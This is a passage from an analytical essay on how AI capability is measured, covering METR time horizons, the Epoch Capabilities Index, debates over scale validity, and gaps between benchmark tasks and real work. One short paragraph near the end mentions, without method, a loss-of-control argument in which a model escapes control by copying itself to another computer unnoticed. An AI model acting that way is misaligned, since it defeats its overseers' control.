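| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. Among newer models, the change of suite alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The trend therefore depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

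The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. It is less than fourfold a year when measured from 2019 and seventeenfold when measured from 2024, though the second estimate uses a much shorter record. All of these rates are exponential. Whether the differences between them mean that growth itself is accelerating depends on which curve is fitted to the data.

The individual horizons on the newer suite were as follows.

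| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

These intervals are wide enough to overlap for neighbouring models, and the estimates can change with details of the set-up. When METR ran o3 on the same original tasks with the old and new testing software, it estimated 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other.

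METR calculated all the January figures before it found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. METR (2026) corrected the mistake in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are about six and a half doublings apart. Even if Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and GPT-4 lost nothing, the doubling time between them would lengthen by only about 5%.

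### When models outgrew the suite

The correction stemmed from a larger problem. When a model passes most of the tasks, few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends more on how the analyst draws the curve. This became obvious with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

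In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model goes from always failing one of those five to always passing it, its success rate at that length rises by 20 percentage points. Using the β from the worked example, a rise from 40% to 60% corresponds to a horizon two and a half times as long. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

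The human times were also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, since each attempt takes at least a working day and many fail.

METR responded with a new set of longer tasks, TH2, published on 20 November 2026. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows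 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did less well than at coding.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. It equals about 110 days, which is just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days around METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. So the November figure fits the pace METR had already measured for recent models, and doesn't by itself show that the pace has increased. Both news reports make the pace look slightly faster because they compare the update with an original chart on which, they say, task length doubled every four months. The doubling time on that chart was seven months, and four months is closer to the later 131-day estimate.

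The result also tests a forecast. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. By March she considered her predictions for software engineering much too conservative. The result, a working week of about 40 hours, was near the top of her original range. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite in between. As Faisal notes, the human times for the new tasks are also mostly estimates, so METR has extended its chart to longer tasks without solving the problem of timing them.

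### How much depends on the human times

METR's original analysis treats each task's length as exact, although it may be based on a handful of people's times or an educated guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these lengths when estimating the time horizons and their trend. AI wrote nearly all of the code for this reanalysis, but the code is public, so others can check it.

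The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The increase makes sense because METR averages only successful attempts, and someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that.

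People also work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's timings were systematically too short or too long by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be about 7 hours or about 37.

An error like that doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by 2.3 moves the whole line up by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. It does shift the date at which models reach a given horizon, by four to five months at the recent rates of one doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months. The error therefore matters far more for judging whether a model can do a day's work than for judging whether horizons are growing exponentially.

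Errors that grow or shrink with task length change the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues probably ran into one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too short, especially for easier tasks, which would make early models' horizons look too short and growth since then look too fast.

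One possible bias of this kind is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the rest of the group would have needed, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Overestimated lengths for the longest tasks would mean that horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

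A rough calculation suggests that such errors would have to be very large to change the doubling time much. Going from a horizon of four minutes, about that of GPT-4, to one of 16 hours takes 7.9 doublings. If the 16-hour tasks really took people 32 hours, there would be 8.9 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be 11% shorter. If they took eight hours, it would be 14% longer. For the doubling time to be a full year instead of 131 days, tasks that METR lists at 16 hours would have to take people about half an hour.

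## Why the same progress looks exponential on one scale and steady on another

METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, about 60 times as long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a much wider range of benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, while the best ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line that became steeper in 2024.

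METR and Epoch tested many of the same models and mostly agree on which are better. Their results look so different because METR measures capability in minutes and Epoch measures it in index points. Whether capability is growing exponentially therefore depends partly on which unit is better, and it's possible that neither is a good one.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and scores at either extreme give little idea of how good a model is. To get a longer record, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch uses the same method for the ECI.

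The method resembles item-response theory, which deals with a similar problem in schools. Suppose one student gets 80% on one exam and another gets 60% on a different exam. The second student may still be the better one, if that exam was harder. Other students who took both exams provide the missing link, because their results show how much harder it was. Item-response theory uses such overlaps to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results. Ho and colleagues do this with whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because many developers publish only total scores. Their formula is

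score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a high α is good at separating models of similar capability near D, but gives nearly all other models scores close to 0% or 100%.

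Ho and colleagues estimate C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, it predicts 4% and 50%. The same increase in capability raises the score by 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one.

Ho and colleagues estimated capability from 1,324 benchmark scores across 179 models. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force the estimates to rise in a straight line. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

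One number per model works this well because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Among 15 benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and now easy benchmark. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19% higher on the new one, so neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is. Epoch does say that the scale is linear, which is a claim to have an interval scale but not a ratio scale. On a linear scale,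 a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

### Converting points into minutes

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that this formula fitted fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours, both close to METR's own estimates. Because C is in the exponent, adding 0.19 to it always doubles the horizon. The best models' capability scores had been rising by about 0.55 a year, which under the formula means horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. So the same progress can be a straight line when measured in capability scores and an exponential curve when measured in minutes.

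Newer results show the same pattern. The table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI with METR's horizons. The horizons for the two Opus models include METR's March 2026 correction, and the others are its January estimates.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | ECI points above GPT-4 | Doublings of GPT-4's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 1 hour | 15.6 | 4.1 |
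| o3 | 147.1 | 2 hours | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 4.9 hours | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 28.8 | 7.7 |

Relative to GPT-4, every model in the table gained about four ECI points for each doubling of the horizon. Epoch estimated roughly five when it launched the index. The relationship isn't exact, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI but horizons that differ by about a third.

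The success rate on a fixed task gives a third picture. Suppose a model's horizon doubles in every period and its β, the steepness in METR's formula, stays at 0.6. Its results on a two-hour task would change like this:

| Period | Time horizon | Ability, in doublings | Odds of success on a two-hour task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |
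| 2 | 1 hour | 2 | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 4 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 8 hours | 5 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 16 hours | 6 | 6.0 to 1 | 86% |
| 7 | 32 hours | 7 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

The horizon and the odds grow exponentially, ability rises steadily, and the success rate rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%, then more and more slowly. Someone who looked only at the last few success rates might conclude that progress was coming to an end.

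### Whether progress sped up in 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. At four or five points per doubling, 14 points a year corresponds to horizons that double every 3.4 to 4.3 months. METR's own estimates for recent models, 89 to 131 days, are similar.

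Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

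Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch says developers have not trained their models for these conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

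A steeper line means more points per year on the ECI, but a shorter doubling time on the logarithmic scale Epoch used for horizons. Growth in horizons was therefore exponential both before and after the line steepened. It would be faster than exponential only if the line kept curving upwards. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with item-response theory and found that four differently shaped curves fitted them equally well, so the data can't settle whether horizons are growing that fast.

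Ho and colleagues had earlier found weaker evidence for an acceleration. They found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Epoch's later study is more convincing because Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted. Its main limitation is that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes it easy to train models on such problems, and skills without that advantage may not have sped up as much.

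### The case against treating minutes as ability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure of AI is an interval scale for capability. If so, a chart can show that models have improved, but we can't infer from its shape whether capability itself grew steadily or exponentially.

Lewis objects to the ECI's use of σ. The formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark (with α set to 1) as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, only because of σ's shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well, explaining 87% of the variation against 86% for σ. Lewis accepts that the broad trend would look much the same with either function.

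He is more worried about the benchmarks. People design new ones to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. If models improved more slowly while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, scores could keep rising at the same rate. The formula can be used to tell this apart from real progress only on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched.

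The jumps between GPT models show how much the choice of scale matters. Many people were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' scores, the second step was possibly twice as large as the first. Lewis calculates that it was about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Ho and colleagues suspect that sparse data makes their estimates for older models less reliable. Lewis thinks the distances between scores never reliably tracked how impressive a model is.

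His argument about time horizons starts from raw scores, meaning the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. When he compared these with the horizons, the logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line, and the horizon doubled for about every 6 percentage points. At that rate, a model that goes from 30% to 60% of the tasks doubles its score, but its horizon doubles five times and becomes 32 times as long. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, similarly suggests that horizons may add little information beyond accuracy.

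The line is nearly straight partly because of the mathematics. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. When all the models attempt the same tasks, counting successes usually gives almost the same result as fitting the full formula.

This doesn't make the exponential growth an illusion, because METR measured or estimated the human times separately from the models' results. If difficulty had risen in proportion to human time, steady gains in ability would have added the same number of minutes each year. Lewis therefore needs to explain why equal gains multiply the minutes instead. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. With powers of 2 in place of his powers of 10, the relationship is

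T = 2^(D − A)

where T is the time a person needs, D is the task's difficulty and A is the person's ability. One more step of difficulty doubles the time, and one more step of ability halves it. An AI with capability C has an even chance at tasks whose difficulty is also C, so its horizon is 2^(C − A). If C rises by one step every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. On this view ability has been rising steadily, and the exponential comes from how long people take over hard tasks.

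Some evidence supports this kind of relationship. Psychologists find that the times people take on tests usually differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and commonly model those times with equations like this one. METR's timings vary in a similar way. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between about one-third and three times the task's true length.

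But the evidence can't prove that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability, because difficulty has no independent unit. One could instead measure difficulty in minutes, and ability would then grow exponentially. Lewis concedes that the choice of scale is a matter of interpretation, and defends his own by showing what the alternative implies.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured ability, the 426-minute gain over two and a half months would exceed all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same upgrade added 5 of the 29 points gained since GPT-4. The ECI gain is much closer to how people would describe a new version of an existing model.

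These horizon estimates are uncertain. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and when METR used only its private tasks, the horizon was just over 7 hours. With either figure, the gain over 293 minutes would be smaller than all earlier gains combined. But Lewis's argument doesn't depend on this pair, because whenever a horizon more than doubles, the gain is larger than all earlier gains combined.

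Someone could accept that result and say that our intuitions are wrong, perhaps because we judge ability on a compressed scale, much as our eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness. Lewis replies that we would then have to say that a child who grows up to earn a doctorate in mathematics improves by many orders of magnitude. On that scale, an AI could be 100 times as good as an average expert and still be far behind the best one, so "a hundred times better" would be much less alarming than it sounds.

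### A bend that could come from joining two tests

Lewis also offers an explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines tasks that take a few seconds with tasks that take minutes or hours. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steadily improving models will gain points slowly on the short tasks and faster once they reach the long ones. The horizon would then appear to grow faster even though ability was still improving at the same rate.

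Long tasks could well be more sensitive in this way, because many steps all have to go right. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%. They differ by three percentage points on a single step, but on a task with 20 such steps, the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 67%.

This would help explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted the model's failures on short tasks as successes. METR found that failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at nine hours. Lewis adds that if success really falls more gradually across short tasks than across long ones, a single curve can't fit both well.

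The ECI may have a similar problem. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. So the tests may have caused the bends in both the ECI and METR's horizons, in which case one bend isn't independent evidence for the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no bend.

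Lewis calls this far from conclusive. Epoch's formula is supposed to allow for differences in sharpness, and if it does so correctly, the acceleration is real. The timing also counts against his account of METR's data. METR's short tasks take people 30 seconds at most, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. The join between short and long tasks therefore poorly explains why horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2023.

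METR has a different worry, that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. The formula behind the chart is also based on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs.

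They estimated a separate difficulty for each task, mainly from how often the AIs solved it. They then fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. The curve could rise at different rates in different places, but it could not fall.

The curve of task difficulty for AI against task length is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 25-minute task in METR's suite is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical 3-minute one. A small improvement can carry a model's horizon across most of that range, but the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. The flat stretch covers nearly four of the roughly 14 doublings between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

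Nguyen and Fithian checked that they weren't just fitting noise by predicting results on groups of related tasks they had left out of the fitting. Both versions of their method predicted better than the shared-slope version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

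Nguyen and Fithian treat this as a question of construct validity, which is how far a test measures what people take it to measure. Across METR's whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. But among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, it predicts very little, so a longer horizon within that range is weak evidence of greater ability.

Before their study, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised a related problem in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that the measure leaves out expertise on purpose. Models could already solve Olympiad problems that very few people can, but still failed at everyday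 jobs with several steps. He thinks task length may come closer to capturing agency, perhaps because longer tasks require more actions, though he called this speculative.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an ability score, separate from its horizon. Their model, known as a Rasch model, gives every AI the same slope, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any task of known difficulty by the same factor. With a suitable choice of zero and unit, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons on the logarithmic chart with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match. Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched visibly less well. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability, measured by the odds of success on METR's tasks, than of time horizons in minutes.

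This gives Lewis's interpretation some support, since the straight line on METR's chart can be read as ability rising by equal steps. But those steps are in the odds of completing METR's software tasks. They would be equal steps in general capability only if the odds measured it well, and Lewis doubts that any set of test questions can. A straight line on the ECI has the same weakness. If these charts can't prove that capability is growing exponentially, they can't prove steady growth either.

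Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth in horizons as "entirely empirical", but they warn that the flat stretch may not be the only one. METR's 228 tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody can assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond that. The working-week horizon METR reported in November, using longer tasks, could therefore represent a larger or smaller step than the same proportional increase did before.

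### Where "exponential" still applies

The best argument for measuring AI capability by task length in minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour. It is easier to see the value of an AI that can do a task worth eight hours of wages than of one with an ECI of 155. If usefulness rose in proportion to task length, it would be growing exponentially even if intelligence were not. Lewis finds this more reasonable than treating minutes as a measure of intelligence, but he doubts that task length is so simply related to economic value.

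METR also says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs a person's help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. Hours of human work are a meaningful unit, but a model with twice the horizon won't necessarily save twice as many hours.

Anyone arguing about AI still has to account for the growth in horizons. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has since found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work. Even if Lewis's equation correctly explains the exponential shape, the growth is just as real.

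Predictions about task length don't require a scale of intelligence. METR considers its most important results to be the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend reaches tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. That date was 2030 at the original pace. People can check this prediction by giving models month-long tasks, even if they disagree about how much more intelligent a model must be to finish them. Describing the trend as a steady rise in ability would not change the predicted date.

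The length of the software tasks frontier models can complete has grown exponentially. If METR's formula holds, their odds of success on a given task have too. "AI capability is growing exponentially" is defensible as shorthand for either trend, but not as a claim that AI is becoming twice as intelligent every few months or that the latest model improved more than all its predecessors combined. Both of those claims treat minutes of task length as a measure of intelligence.

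The second premise of the argument about loss of control still holds as a claim about the tasks AI can do. That version may be more useful, because a model would escape control by completing particular tasks, such as copying itself to another computer unnoticed, so it matters when it can do them.

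## Whether benchmark tasks stand for real work

Most people who share METR's chart are interested in work in general, not just software tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, such posts usually imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike a lot of human work.

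How much the gap between test tasks and real work matters depends on whether it stays the same size. If the real tasks AI can do are always a tenth as long as the test tasks it can do, both lengths grow at the same rate, and AI reaches any given length on real work 3.3 doublings later, or one to two years at the rates METR has measured. If AI improves more slowly at real work, the gap keeps widening, and METR's doubling time is too short for forecasting real work. Most studies have measured the gap at only one point in time.

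### Messy tasks and code that passes its tests

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as an environment that changes during the task, mistakes that can't be undone, and no way to check the answer. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

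Models did worse on messier tasks. After allowing for task length, each extra point of messiness cut the success rate by about 8%. But Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. This suggests that the gap is constant, at least within METR's suite, where even the messier half is tidy by the standards of most jobs.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) next looked at the scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the projects' own tests on the resulting code, then had people read one attempt at each task and judge whether the project could merge it (add it to the shared code) without substantial extra work. About 38% of all attempts passed the tests, but none of the attempts people read was ready to merge.

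The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, including missing core functions, too few tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. Often the central code worked but the rest was unfinished. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. A score of zero therefore understates how useful the model was.

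METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real problems from open-source software. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of its projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, a figure METR adjusted because maintainers don't always agree about what to merge.

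According to daily.dev's summary of the study, maintainers rejected some of the code over style or quality, but rejected other code because it broke something else or didn't do its main job. The automatic tests should have caught those faults. The maintainers' judgments also suggested slower improvement over time than the benchmark scores did, which would mean the gap is widening, but this was one of the study's weaker findings.

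METR does not conclude that the models had reached a fundamental limit, because the AI agents could not revise rejected code in response to a maintainer's comments, as human developers normally can. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a benchmark that reuses them may fail a valid solution that takes a different approach.

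### Tasks that call for judgment

A person can read a piece of code and say whether it works. Choosing a research question or deciding which evidence matters is harder to grade and harder to train. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to success, so it works poorly when nobody will know for months whether a choice was good.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added two tasks of this kind to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people did.

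Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations from the first task useful. But it also quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful, since it might be competent but not one that METR would want to run.

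METR's wording describes progress, which the remark about usefulness doesn't mention. But two points on a verbal scale aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

Signs of the same weakness appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

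OpenAI similarly distinguishes between carrying out research tasks and directing research. In September, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI has an incentive to make its systems sound impressive, so its admission that they need this direction is fairly good evidence that they do.

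### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, objects that judging models by a 50% success rate makes them look more capable than they are, since few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional stretch of length h:

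P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives h × log₂(1/P), the longest task at which the agent succeeds with probability P. The table below shows the results for a horizon of 16 hours. Its last two columns give the time until the agent could do a 16-hour task at each success rate, if horizons double every four months (roughly the recent pace) or every seven (the original one).

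| Success rate | Longest task | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 3.8 | 15 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

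An agent with a two-day horizon at 50% reliability is therefore 99% reliable only on 15-minute jobs. Marcus is right that the headline number sounds better than it is. But in the table, six doublings separate 50% from 99%, so under steady exponential growth, requiring 99% would delay each milestone by about two to four years but would not rule it out.

That reply assumes horizons keep growing exponentially. It also assumes the ratio between the 99% and 50% horizons stays the same, meaning every kind of failure becomes rarer as horizons grow. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, so nobody has checked the second assumption directly.

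The available data fit Ord's curve only loosely. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), copying figures from METR's report, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Ord's curve would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The discrepancy is larger for very short tasks. The curve predicts that Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, would succeed at more than 99.6% of tasks shorter than four minutes, but the model succeeded at 98%.

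If 2% of runs fail for reasons unrelated to task length, such as a misread instruction, then lengthening the horizon can't raise reliability to 99%, and developers would have to fix those failures separately. Some of the failures may come from faults in the tasks themselves. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, but it calculates both from the same fitted curve.

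Failures also cluster by task. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, whereas if its mistakes were random, it would have succeeded at each task about half the time. Much of the apparent unreliability is therefore an inability to do particular tasks, and an employer who learned which ones could hand over the rest with more confidence than the 50% success rate suggests.

In some work, a low success rate matters less because an agent can try many times. By Ord's formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has only a 6% chance of completing a 64-hour task, but a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. That figure would be lower if the attempts tended to fail together. There must also be an easy way to recognise a successful attempt, as there is for a mathematical proof but usually not for a business plan.

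### Tasks that employees assign

A more direct approach is to measure how AI does on the work people actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives figures on the use of agents by the company's own researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. Success varied widely with the type of work. The agents completed 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

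The same week, METR's update gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week. The writer Ramez Naam thinks the contrast discredits METR's chart as a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's measure, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI could do the companies' own work with 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

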